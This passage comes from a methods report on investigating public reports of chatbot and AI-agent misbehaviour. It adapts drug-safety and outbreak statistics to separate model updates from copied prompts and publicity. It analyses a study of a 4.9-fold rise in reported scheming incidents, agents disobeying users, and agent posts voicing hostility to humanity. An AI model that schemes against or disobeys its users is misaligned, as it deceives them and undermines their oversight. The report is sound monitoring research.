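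A chatbot investigation can follow the same order, but the second phase is harder. State registries record cancers whether or not anyone has raised an alarm, and population figures supply the denominator. Investigators of chatbot behaviour have only voluntary reports and no count of conversations, so their situation is closer to that of people who monitor medicines.

### Comparing shares of reports

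Drug safety monitors often do not know how many people took a drug or how many side effects went unreported. Disproportionality analysis needs only the reports themselves. If a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs, a possible link between them is worth investigating.

The same method works on a collection of chatbot complaints. In this invented example, an investigator has 10,000 complaints of every kind, and 100 of them describe the behaviour under investigation:

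| | Reports of the behaviour | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| Other models | c = 60 | d = 8,940 | 9,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the two commonest measures:

proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

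reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

The behaviour accounts for 4% of the reports about model A and 0.67% of the reports about other models, so the proportional reporting ratio is 6.0. The reporting odds ratio compares reports of the behaviour with all other reports, and is 6.2. The two ratios are close when the behaviour makes up a small share of reports. To find the 95% interval for the odds ratio, the investigator takes its natural logarithm, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and converts back. The interval runs from 4.1 to 9.3. Analysts commonly flag a model-behaviour pair for review if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports.

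A third measure, the information component, starts from the number of reports that would be expected if the behaviour had no connection with the model:

expected = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + c + d)

information component = log₂ (observed ÷ expected)

Model A has 40 reports where 10 would be expected, so its information component is 2. A value of 0 means no excess, and each additional point means the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles.

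Any of these measures can jump when counts are very small. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from VigiBase. Up to 1998, the database had one report linking autism with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, when 0.03 were expected, a ratio of 33. To limit such jumps, analysts "shrink" the information component towards 0, commonly by adding 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. The ratio then falls to 2.8, which Fusaroli and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Adding 0.5 makes little difference when counts are large, so model A's score drops only from 2 to 1.9.

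### Removing reports that came from one prompt

Suppose the investigator now finds that 30 of model A's 40 reports came from people who had pasted the same prompt. The interval of 4.1 to 9.3 treated them as 30 separate pieces of evidence, although they have one origin. Removing them tests whether the excess depends on the prompt:

| Reports removed | Model A | Other models | Proportional reporting ratio | Reporting odds ratio (95% interval) | Information component, shrunk |
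|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 1,000 | 60 of 9,000 | 6.0 | 6.2 (4.1 to 9.3) | 1.9 |
| 30 from model A only | 10 of 970 | 60 of 9,000 | 1.55 | 1.55 (0.8 to 3.0) | 0.5 |
| 30 from model A, 45 from other models | 10 of 970 | 15 of 8,955 | 6.2 | 6.2 (2.8 to 13.9) | 1.8 |

Most of the excess is gone in the second row. The interval includes 1, so the ten remaining reports are compatible with no excess, but they are too few to rule out a threefold excess. Keeping one of the 30 reports to represent the prompt would raise the odds ratio to 1.7, and the interval would still include 1.

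But the second row is a fair comparison only if nobody used the prompt on the other models. If 45 of their 60 reports also came from the prompt, as in the third row, removing those too returns the odds ratio to 6.2. In that case, removing only model A's prompted reports would have hidden a real difference between the models.

This mistake is easy to make because the investigator probably began with model A's viral posts and asked those users where their prompts came from. The investigator must therefore write down the removal rule and apply it to every report. For example, the rule might exclude any report whose prompt contains a particular sentence or whose author names the original post as the source. The investigator should also check that prompts are missing about as often from model A's reports as from the others. If most of model A's reports show the prompt and most of the others do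 not, even a uniform rule will remove more reports from model A.

The figures are worth publishing both with and without the reports that used copied prompts. The remaining reports are evidence of whether the behaviour arises without the prompt. The full set still matters to a developer whose model follows a prompt that rival models refuse.

### What the ratios leave out

The ratio describes the make-up of the complaints, which can change for unrelated reasons, so a ratio of 6 does not mean that model A misbehaves six times as often as other models. If the developer fixed a billing fault and model A's other complaints fell from 960 to 480, its proportional reporting ratio would rise from 6.0 to 11.5 even though the behaviour had not changed. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using such ratios to compare the safety of different drugs and regard the method as a first screen before experts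 read the individual reports.

The comparison group also has to have a similar chance of the event being reported. VigiBase holds 36 reports of growth retardation after polio vaccination, compared with 11 expected. But most people who receive the vaccine are small children, and growth retardation is a childhood diagnosis. When Fusaroli and colleagues compared only children between 28 days and two years old, they found 34 reports, compared with 31 expected. Similarly, coding agents have more opportunities to delete files than chatbots that only answer questions. An investigator studying deleted files should therefore compare one coding agent with others, so that an apparent excess doesn't simply reflect what coding agents are used for.

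A flood of reports about another product can hide a real excess, an effect known as masking. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of a type of muscle breakdown called rhabdomyolysis. They account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase, which raised the expected number for every other drug. By 2003, the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 reports of the condition against 23 expected, so no excess was apparent. After Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, there were 14 against 6 expected. The ordinary analysis had not detected this excess until 2010. A viral episode involving one popular chatbot could hide the same behaviour in a less popular one. Rerunning the analysis without the viral product is a simple check.

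### What publicity does to reports of side effects

Publicity can undermine all of these comparisons because it may increase reports of one side effect for one drug. Researchers call this notoriety bias or stimulated reporting. The best-known case is the MMR vaccine. After a fraudulent and since-retracted paper claimed that the vaccine caused autism, VigiBase received 42 reports linking the two in 1999, when 0.4 were expected. Reports linking autism to other vaccines also rose, although none of these vaccines causes autism.

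New Zealand provides a more detailed record. In 2017, the government's medicines agency moved 45,000 patients onto a different generic version of venlafaxine. Newspapers ran stories about patients who felt worse in February and April 2018, and television news did so from September to November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, compared monthly reports to the national side-effects centre:

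| | Before the coverage | During the television coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 6.0 | 79.3 |
| Suicidal thoughts, mentioned on television | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Dizziness, not mentioned on television | 0.2 | 7.0 |

Reports averaged 25.5 a month during the newspaper coverage, then fell back before the first television item. The generic had been in use since the previous year, so a sudden change in the drug probably doesn't explain two surges that coincided with news coverage. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surges to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm feel unwell or blame ordinary symptoms on a medicine. Some patients may instead have reported problems they already had, and it is impossible to tell from the database which reports arose this way. The study also doesn't prove that television has a stronger effect than print, since the television audience may have already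 read the newspaper stories.

Other studies have found little effect. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined reports about 100 drugs before and after safety alerts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For 43 of the drugs, it could also measure the change around a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Over the following two quarters, reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and by at least 50% after seven of each.

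The sham dates show how often reports rise without an alert, but they may not be a neutral baseline. Hoffman and colleagues found that, over a full year, reports of the specific side effects named in alerts rose by a median of 59% after the sham dates and fell by 5% after the real ones. Reports were evidently rising in the year before the FDA acted, which may be why it acted. Comparing reports after an alert with that earlier rise could hide a modest publicity effect.

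Two later studies also found no general jump. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, followed 11 substances that European regulators had placed under additional monitoring. None showed an immediate increase in reports, although reports grew somewhat over time. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* (2019), a conference abstract, found that the reporting odds ratio rose for 14 drugs after FDA alerts and fell for 17. It concluded that the bias does not exist in that database. That conclusion is too strong, because the average effect can be near zero even when a few drugs are strongly affected, and Hoffman and colleagues saw clear surges for some.

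These findings are easier to reconcile if the kind of publicity matters. Many patients never see a regulator's notice, but in the New Zealand broadcasts, patients described particular symptoms to hundreds of thousands of viewers at a time. A viral screenshot is more like the broadcasts, because it presents one person's experience and shows readers what to look for. Publicity is therefore a serious possible explanation whenever reports follow a popular post, but an investigator still needs evidence that it had an effect.

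Some of these methods can be applied directly to AI incident reports. An investigator can measure the change in reports around several ordinary dates before the viral post, much as Hoffman's team used sham alerts, to see how much the count usually changes. The investigator can also track reports of behaviours that the post did not mention. If those rise too, people are probably reporting more of everything. This comparison needs caution because publicity can affect the control as well. In the New Zealand figures, dizziness rose even though television did not mention it.

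The main difference from medicine side effects is that publicity about a chatbot can lead people to produce new incidents on demand. Someone who reads about a strange reply can paste the prompt and get one within a minute. The same post can therefore set off both reporting contagion and user-seeded contagion. To tell them apart, the investigator can count reports of conversations held before the post separately from reports by people who tried the prompt after reading about it.

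### Testing the 4.9-fold rise in scheming reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in scheming-related incidents with the growth in two broader counts:

| Count from X | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | about 53,449 | 1.7 times |
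| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

These figures allow a rough version of the observed-to-expected test. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, the last month would have had about 112 of them. The 319 incidents are 2.9 times that number. Growth in line with general negative posts would have given about 82, and 319 is 3.9 times as many. (The paper gives 4.2 for the second comparison, apparently because it used rounded percentages.)

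A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison also rules out the simplest reporting explanation, that people were posting more about all kinds of AI problems and incident reports rose in proportion. Something changed that affected credible scheming reports more than other complaints.

The rise might have come from publicity about scheming in particular. During the television coverage in New Zealand, all reports rose 13-fold and reports of suicidal thoughts rose 60-fold. Anyone who used the total as a baseline would have found a more than fourfold excess of suicidal thoughts and might have blamed the drug. General complaints about AI are an equally weak baseline when publicity focuses on one kind of misbehaviour. Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw. A post needed a screenshot or transcript to count as credible, so if more people attached one, the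 number of counted incidents would rise even if agents behaved as before.

Wider use of agents would have a similar effect. OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. An agent that can edit files and send emails has more ways to disobey a user than a chatbot that only writes replies, and it leaves more visible damage. If people moved their work from chatbots to agents, incidents could multiply while the volume of complaints on X barely changed. Neither of the broader counts measures how many agents were running or for how long.

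The remaining possibility is a change in propensity, meaning that newer models were more likely to scheme given the same opportunity. The researchers say their method cannot reliably track this. Several combinations of causes could explain the growth in reported incidents. If the use of agents, the rate of incidents per session and the share of incidents that users posted had each grown 1.7 times, the total would have grown 4.9 times. (Screened posts also grew 1.7 times, but this is a coincidence.) A fivefold increase in use with no change in the models would fit about as well, as would a tenfold increase in use with models that schemed half as often.

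Counting incidents separately for each model version would narrow the possible explanations. If reports also rose fivefold for a version that stayed the same throughout the period, the rise could not be due to a change in that version's propensity for the behaviour. Determining whether it came from more use or more reporting would then require the number of agent sessions each month, which the companies running the agents could provide.

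## Reading the timing of reports and who could have seen what

The order of events can rule out some explanations that the number of reports cannot. A user can't have copied a prompt that nobody had written yet, and an update can't have affected a conversation that ended before its release. Investigators therefore need to know when each conversation took place and what the user could have read by then.

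### Plotting cases by the date of the conversation

Outbreak investigators draw an epidemic curve, a bar chart of the number of people who fell ill on each date. They use the date the illness began because the date of a report also depends on when the patient saw a doctor. For a chatbot, the matching date is that of the conversation. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves at a steady rate for four weeks, and one user's post about it goes viral in the fourth:

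| Week | Conversations, by date held | Conversations, by date posted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 19 |

Both columns describe the same 24 conversations. The problem seems to grow more than ninefold in the last week if we count by posting date, but shows no growth if we count by conversation date.

A curve of reports by conversation date can also be distorted. Someone who searches old chats after reading a viral post will find last week's more easily than last year's, so the curve tends to overrepresent conversations from around the time of the publicity. Counts for the newest days are also incomplete because some users have yet to post, so a drop at the right-hand end may disappear a week later. CDC's *How to Read an Epi Curve* explains that outbreak investigators likewise keep updating their curve as people report new illnesses.

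CDC teaches three basic shapes for a graph of cases over time. When people encounter one source briefly, such as a single meal, cases rise quickly to a peak and fall gradually, mostly within one incubation period (the time between exposure and illness). When a source persists, as contaminated peanut butter did in the United States in 2008 and 2009, cases climb slowly and may level off. An illness that passes from person to person can produce a series of taller and taller peaks, one incubation period apart, as measles did in Aberdeen, South Dakota, in the winter of 1970.

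A software fault that reaches every user at once should produce a sudden rise in cases, and cases should stop when the developer fixes it. If a prompt spreads through small groups, cases should increase slowly at first and then faster. Publicity alone should produce a jump in posts but leave the number of conversations showing the behaviour roughly level.

### Why the shapes overlap for chatbots

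Real outbreaks rarely match the textbook shapes, and chatbot outbreaks are even harder to read because developers often release an update to a small share of users first. For example, a faulty update might cause 100 cases a day if everyone had it. If it reaches 5% of users on Monday, 20% on Wednesday, 50% on Friday and everyone by the following Monday, the daily count on those days will be 5, 20, 50 and 100. That looks like a behaviour spreading from user to user, although nobody has copied anything. The best clue is that the daily count levels off once every user has the update.

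A viral post can make user-seeded contagion look like a software fault. If 100,000 people see a prompt in one afternoon and 1% try it, they will produce 1,000 cases before evening, a rise as steep as a software fault would cause. An epidemiologist might reasonably call the post a point source, but here it counts as user-seeded contagion because the cases depend on a text that users took from one another.

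Agents' posts on Moltbook show how hard this kind of spread is to recognise. Li found that, on average, 91% of the content on six viral themes appeared in new posts rather than replies, and concluded that people had broadcast the themes, rather than agents developing them in conversation. But an agent can read a post about a new religion and write its own without replying to the first, so copying through a shared feed would produce the same pattern.

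Reports of a behaviour that spreads through shared prompts are unlikely to come in evenly spaced peaks like those of a measles outbreak, because prompts have no incubation period. One reader may try a prompt within a minute, while another saves it for a month.

Single cases can be more informative than the shape of the curve. In one of CDC's teaching examples, 17 people in a town caught hepatitis A, and the first fell ill almost three weeks before the others. That gap is about one incubation period, so the first patient may have been the source. An isolated early chatbot case could likewise be the source of later ones, or it could show that the behaviour existed before anyone spread it. An investigator can start by checking whether that user posted the conversation where the later users might have seen it.

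Precise times matter, including the time zone. A conversation at 10 am in Los Angeles took place two hours after a post made at 4 pm in London on the same day, although its local time is earlier.

### Testing for pairs close in both time and place

If users pick up a behaviour from others around them, cases from the same place should tend to occur close together in time. E. G. Knox published a test of this in 1964. It checks whether cases that are close in space are also close in time more often than chance would explain (Pemmaraju, 2020, *Knox Space-Time Interaction Test*). For chatbot reports, membership of the same online community, such as a forum or group chat, can stand in for living nearby.

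Take 20 reports. Each can pair with 19 others, and dividing by two to avoid counting pairs twice gives 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. The investigator calls two conversations close in time if they took place within two days of each other, and finds:

| | Same community | Different communities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close in time | 15 | 23 | 38 |
| Not close in time | 15 | 137 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 160 | 190 |

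If time and community were unrelated, the same share of pairs would be close in time in both columns. That share is 38 ÷ 190, or 20%, and 20% of the 30 same-community pairs is 6. The investigator observed 15, two and a half times as many.

If 6 pairs are expected, the probability of 15 or more is about 0.001 under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events. But Meyer writes in *knox*, the manual page for a software version of the test, that the formula works well only when close pairs are a small share of all pairs. Meyer's example has 204 close pairs out of 56,280. In the table above, 20% of pairs are close in time and 16% share a community, so the investigator should use a permutation test instead.

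The permutation test keeps every report in its community and reassigns the 20 dates at random. The computer counts the pairs that are now close in both respects, then repeats the shuffle, perhaps 999 times. If only one shuffle produces 15 or more such pairs, the p-value is (1 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.002. Adding 1 to each number includes the real arrangement in the count. The pairs are not independent, since changing one report's date affects all 19 pairs that include it. Shuffling dates between whole reports accounts for this.

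Because of that dependence, the result could rest on a single episode. Suppose the 20 reports include six from one community, five from another, three from a third, two from each of two more, and two from users who share a community with no other reporter. This gives the 30 same-community pairs in the table. If the six users in the first community all had their conversations within the same two days, they alone would supply all 15 close pairs.

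Kreis, Lupatsch and colleagues (2017) made this kind of check on 1,282 Swiss cases in *Space-Time Clustering of Childhood Leukemia*. They found 152 pairs of children born less than 1 km and two years apart, compared with 128 expected. Most of the excess came from small groups. For example, there were 82 groups of exactly two children, when chance would have produced about 69.

Their study also shows how the choice of limits can introduce the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. They tried 20 combinations of distance and time and kept the one with the strongest evidence, which had a p-value of 0.014. After they adjusted for the other combinations, the p-value rose to 0.12, which is weak evidence of clustering. An investigator of chatbot reports could easily commit the fallacy by trying one, two, three and seven days with several definitions of a community, then keeping the strongest result. The limits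 therefore belong in the plan written before counting, and it helps to report how the result changes under other limits.

Kreis and colleagues also adjusted for uneven population changes, which can create false clusters. Online communities change size much faster than Swiss towns. If a forum triples its membership in a week, its cases will cluster in that week even if each member's risk is constant.

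A positive Knox test shows a link between time and community, but copying is only one possible cause, so the result does not prove copying. For example, a faulty update to a coding tool will produce a cluster of cases in that tool's forum within days, because the members all use it. Members may also have read the same newspaper article, or started asking a new kind of question because of something in the news.

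A negative result is just as ambiguous. *Space Time Processes*, a set of teaching notes, describes a flu epidemic that begins with one carrier and spreads so fast that people far apart fall ill at about the same time. Similarly, a prompt that reaches every large forum in one afternoon would produce reports across those forums at about the same time, and the test could miss the spread.

### Models in which one event sets off others

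Pairs are a crude summary of timing. Hawkes models, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, use the whole sequence of events and let each one temporarily raise the chance of more. Statisticians also call them self-exciting models. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, applied one to views of YouTube videos:

rate of events at time t = V(t) + sum over earlier events i of [μᵢ × φ(t − tᵢ)]

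V(t) is the background rate of events, meaning those that no earlier event set off. Event i happens at time tᵢ and directly sets off an average of μᵢ later events, so μᵢ can be large when the person behind the event has many followers. The function φ describes how long people take to respond, and it usually shrinks as time passes after the event.

The average value of μᵢ is the branching ratio, n. Suppose a behaviour arises independently in two conversations a day, and each case leads directly to 0.6 more on average (n = 0.6). Those lead to 0.36 more, and the series continues until each independent case has produced 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases, including itself. The daily total settles at five, of which three are copies. In a steady process, the branching ratio equals the share of cases that earlier cases triggered. If the ratio goes above 1, the total grows until people lose interest or run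 out of others to influence. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) points out that the ratio no longer equals the triggered share once the process stops being steady.

Crane and Sornette wanted to distinguish bursts caused by an outside event from bursts that viewers built up among themselves. They contrast searches for "tsunami", which shot up after the disaster of December 2004 and declined slowly, with searches for "Harry Potter movie", which grew for some time before the film's release and declined about as gradually as they had grown.

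They then examined daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% had little activity or followed a random pattern. The other 10%, roughly 500,000 videos, had bursts, which Crane and Sornette sorted by how much of a video's total came on its busiest day. Views after the peak fell roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ tᵖ, where t is the number of days since the peak and p sets the speed of the fall:

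| Likely history of the video | Share of views on busiest day | Typical p | Views on day 10 as a share of day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside push, little sharing | 80% or more | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside push, much sharing | 20% to 80% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Growth by word of mouth | 20% or less | 0.2 | 63% |

The last column follows from p. The model had predicted exponents of 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ, where θ describes how long individuals take to respond. A single θ of about 0.4 fits all three groups. Videos in the word-of-mouth group also showed clear growth before the peak, while the other two groups showed very little.

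This is good evidence that bursts come in recognisable kinds, but weaker evidence about what caused any particular burst, because Crane and Sornette inferred the causes from the curves and did not check them against a record of which videos YouTube had featured. Mitchell and Cates (2009), in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, simulated the model and recovered the predicted groups. But the speed of decay varied much more among real videos than in the simulations, so the model leaves out something important.

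YouTube also counted every view, while an outsider studying a chatbot sees a small and selective sample of cases. Twenty reports are far too few to estimate p. The build-up before the peak is easier to use. If cases grew for a week before the first news story, the story did not start them, and the investigator should look for earlier sharing or a gradual rollout.

### How an update can pass for contagion

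Fitting a Hawkes model requires an assumption about the background rate, and many analysts assume it is constant. Suppose a chatbot produces one strange conversation a day for 20 days. An unannounced update then raises the rate to ten a day for another ten days, and no user copies any other. A constant background at the average rate of four a day can't explain why 100 of the 120 cases fell in the last ten days, so the fitted model treats many of them as responses to earlier cases, even though the update caused the increase.

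*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) shows how large this error can be. It uses artificial data modelled on financial trading, in which the background rate changed but no event triggered another. The true branching ratio was therefore zero, but the fitted ratio stayed near 1 for almost the whole 14-year record. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) describes the same error in earlier studies of financial markets and earthquakes.

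A short burst of copying can produce a similar number. According to *Transient Supercriticality*, a model that assumes a steady process will give a ratio just below 1 even if events briefly triggered each other at a ratio well above 1, such as 1.35. A ratio of 0.95 may therefore come from a few days of very rapid copying or from an update with no copying.

Comparing two platforms does not avoid the problem. If reports on X tend to follow reports on Reddit, Reddit users may have given X users the idea, or an update may have affected both groups and Reddit users posted sooner. Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, construct pairs of models, one with a hidden common signal and the other with events that trigger each other differently, and prove that both have the same average rates and the same correlations over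 time. No test based on those two properties can tell the models apart. Patterns involving three events at a time sometimes can, but their simulations show that this works poorly on limited data when the signals are weak.

The remedy is to let the background rate change on the dates of known updates and refit the model. If the branching ratio then drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the updates explain most of the apparent contagion. A ratio that stays high is stronger evidence of contagion, though an update unknown outside the company could still explain it.

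### People who follow each other are already alike

Even a perfect record of who follows whom would not by itself show whether one person influenced another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, introduce this problem with a question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him, because they both like thrills and became friends for that reason, or because the bridge is collapsing under them both.

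Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Connected people also tend to share surroundings, which can affect them all at once. Someone who enjoys asking chatbots about consciousness will probably follow others who do, and may use the same product and read the same newsletters. If several of them report that a chatbot claims to be alive, they may have influenced each other, or each may have separately asked about consciousness, the interest that brought them together.

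The economist Charles Manski (1991) analyses a related difficulty, the reflection problem, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A researcher wants to know whether a group's average behaviour affects its members, but the two will move together even if it doesn't, because the members' behaviour makes up the average.

A small example shows why data may not settle the matter. Members of community A each spend 10 hours a week experimenting with chatbots, and have 20 strange conversations per 100 members. Members of community B spend 2 hours and have 4. The researcher supposes that

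member's expected rate = β × community's average rate + γ × hours

where β measures the influence of the group and γ the effect of a member's own experimenting. One solution is β = 0 and γ = 2, in which nobody influences anybody. Another is β = 0.75 and γ = 0.5. For community A that gives 0.75 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, and for community B it gives 0.75 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Both solutions fit perfectly, although one has no social influence and the other attributes three quarters of the rate to it. More members with the same hours would not help.

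If hours also vary within each community, comparing members of the same group helps to isolate γ. This works only if the researcher already knows which group each person responds to. Manski shows that the researcher cannot infer this from behaviour alone, and a chatbot user may read five forums and post in one.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that timing is not enough to identify influence, even though influence runs from earlier behaviour to later behaviour. Suppose Joey and Ian are friends, and Joey has a strange conversation with a chatbot on Monday. This is a sign that Joey likes to probe chatbots and, because they are friends, that Ian does too, which makes Ian likelier to have a strange conversation on Tuesday. Monday's event therefore predicts Tuesday's even if Ian never heard about it. Separating influence from a shared trait requires either measuring the trait or making strong assumptions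 about how the trait, the friendship and the behaviour are related.

Shalizi and Thomas also test a popular method for telling influence from shared traits. Suppose Ian follows Joey, but Joey does not follow Ian. If Joey influences Ian, Joey's behaviour should predict Ian's better than the reverse, while a shared trait might seem to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anyone. In about 77% of them, the behaviour of the people being followed still predicted their followers' behaviour better than the reverse, when an unbiased method would give about 50%. People in the simulation preferred to name friends with average traits, so the followed differed slightly from their followers, and that was enough to create the false result.

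Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, estimated the size of the error in a real network. They followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for five months after the launch of a mobile service, Yahoo! Go. First they shuffled the dates when users adopted the service, much as in a Knox permutation test. Friends were 100% to 500% more likely to adopt within two days of each other than the shuffled dates implied, so by this test the service appeared to spread from friend to friend.

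They then matched each person who had a friend using the service with someone who had no such friend but had been about equally likely to have one. They based the matches on 46 characteristics, including age, location, type of phone and the web pages people viewed. In the first two-week comparison, people with at least one friend using the service were nine times as likely to adopt it as people chosen at random, but only about three times as likely as their matches. Overall, similarity explained more than half of the apparent contagion, and methods that ignored it overestimated influence by 300% to 700%.

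The remaining 49.8% of adoption among people with adopter friends is an upper limit on influence, because friends may also have been alike in ways that Yahoo did not record. These percentages come from one product in 2007, and a strange prompt could spread much more or much less easily. But the timing of the error is likely to matter for chatbots too. The overestimate of influence was largest soon after the launch, when the people adopting the service were most like their friends. Enthusiasts are also likely to be the first to report a chatbot's odd behaviour, so the earliest cluster of reports is the easiest to mistake for spread.

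### Comparisons that help

The most useful reports come from users who could not have seen the suspected seed prompt. A conversation that took place before anyone published the prompt can't have come from that publication. One confirmed example, dated from the chatbot service's own records, shows that the behaviour can arise some other way, but not how often it does. The user may still have received the prompt privately, since a prompt may circulate in private messages for weeks before it reaches a public forum.

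Finding no earlier cases is weaker evidence. If the behaviour had been producing one public report a week on average, the chance of seeing none in four weeks would be only about 2%. If people rarely posted about it before the publicity, the average might be one report every four weeks, and the chance of seeing none in that time would be 37%.

Investigators can also compare reports across languages. If an English prompt spreads on Reddit and Japanese users with no sign of exposure begin to report the behaviour within the same week, a change to the model would explain both sets of reports better than the prompt would, although bilingual users can carry a prompt across in hours. If only English speakers report the behaviour, copying becomes more plausible, but the model may simply behave differently in Japanese. Japanese users may also post on a site that the search did not cover, so the investigator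 should check that their reports of other faults are appearing as usual.

A staggered rollout can separate an update from a seed prompt because, for a time, some users have one without the other. Suppose the behaviour normally appears in one in 10,000 conversations. Three explanations would then predict different rates per 10,000:

| Users | The update causes it | The prompt causes it | The prompt works only on the updated model |
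|---|---|---|---|
| Have the update and saw the prompt | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Have the update only | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Saw the prompt only | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An investigator who studies only the first row, where the viral posts usually are, cannot tell the explanations apart. The comparison works best if the developer chose the first users at random, because paying customers who get an update first may ask different things from free users. This comparison would suit the complaints about ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026, which coincided with a new default model for free users. If paying users who were still on an older model began to complain in the same week, the new default could not fully explain the complaints.

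Investigators can also check whether users' similarity explains their matching reports by looking at reports that could not have influenced the user. Shalizi and Thomas describe how Elwert and Christakis looked for a third person who had the same kind of tie to the subject but no plausible influence on them. For a chatbot user, this could be someone in the same forum who had a strange conversation but told nobody until later. If that person's case predicts the user's as well as a public post does, the prediction probably reflects shared interests.

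A theme's decline after a platform restarts is poor evidence that people had been prompting it. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February 2026, and every agent lost its login, so owners had to reconnect them by hand. Li reasons that themes which depended on people should have faded after the restart. Hostility to humanity fell most sharply, from 0.43% of content to 0.06%. But agents' use of the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that phrase to the platform's own instructions.

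Li's account of who came back first is also inconsistent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a high share of accounts with regular timing between 3 and 6 February to automated agents not needing manual reconnection. An outage can be a good natural experiment only if the investigator knows whom it affected and how.

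### Asking people what they had seen

Manski lists three sources of evidence about social influence: experiments that assign people to groups, records of how people behave, and people's own statements about why they acted. When experiments are impossible and records are ambiguous, interviews may be the only way to learn whether a user had seen the prompt.

CDC's *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks* explains that outbreak investigators interview people who might have been exposed, such as everyone at a shared meal, including those who stayed well. Someone investigating a chatbot likewise needs answers from users who had ordinary conversations. If 30 of 40 users with a strange conversation had seen a viral post beforehand, the investigator needs to know how many comparable users with ordinary conversations had also seen it. If 10 of 40 in that second group had, the odds of exposure were (30 ÷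 10) ÷ (10 ÷ 30) = 9 times as high among the users with strange conversations. If 30 of 40 had, the odds were the same in both groups, and the first figure shows only that the post was popular.

Faulty memory can create such a difference. Suppose half of each group of 40 had seen the post, and it had no effect. People who had a strange conversation have a reason to think back, so 18 of the 20 who saw the post remember it. In the other group, only 10 of the 20 do. The odds ratio is then about 2.5, entirely because one group remembered better.

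Later publicity can create false memories, and other errors push the answer in different directions. A user may have picked up an idea from a post and forgotten seeing it. Someone whose screenshot brought them brief fame has a motive to deny copying, while someone embarrassed by a chatbot's declaration of love may prefer to say that they were testing a prompt.

Records can correct some errors in what people remember seeing. Browser histories, saved posts, likes and messages to friends are timestamped, and the user can look them up during the interview. The investigator can also add an invented post to the list of things people may have seen. If 15% of people claim to remember it, some of the claims about the real post are probably false too, especially if the two posts sound alike.

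Interviews are better at establishing exposure than ruling it out. A dated message from a user thanking a friend for the prompt is strong evidence that the user had it, but a user who honestly says "I had never heard of this" may still have picked up the idea from a video, a joke at work or a friend who had read the post.

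## Tracing a prompt through its copies

People forget where they found a prompt, but the text they pasted may still contain a misspelling or an odd phrase from the version they copied. An investigator can compare such details to reconstruct the prompt lineage, meaning which version came from which. The steps are to recover the prompts, normalise them, find the ones that nearly match, infer the lineage, and check it against dates.

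The main threat to this work is convergence, when texts are similar for reasons other than copying. Two people can choose the same wording by chance, and this is more likely if both asked a chatbot to write the prompt.

### Recovering and normalising the text

The best copy of a prompt is text from a share link or an account export. If only a screenshot survives, the investigator has to retype the prompt or use text-recognition software. The software makes mistakes, such as reading "rn" as "m", and may repeat them in every screenshot with the same font. These would look like errors that users had copied from one another, so the investigator should check each unusual spelling against the image. A line that seems to be missing may just be outside the crop.

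Normalising text removes differences that would interfere with comparison. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, converted copied Facebook posts to lower case and deleted everything except letters and digits before studying them. The investigator should also keep the original text, because a doubled space or stray symbol can itself be evidence of copying. Bennett, Li and Ma (1999), in *Chain Letters Home Page*, published the original of each chain letter they studied alongside the simplified text they gave their software.

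### Measuring how much two prompts overlap

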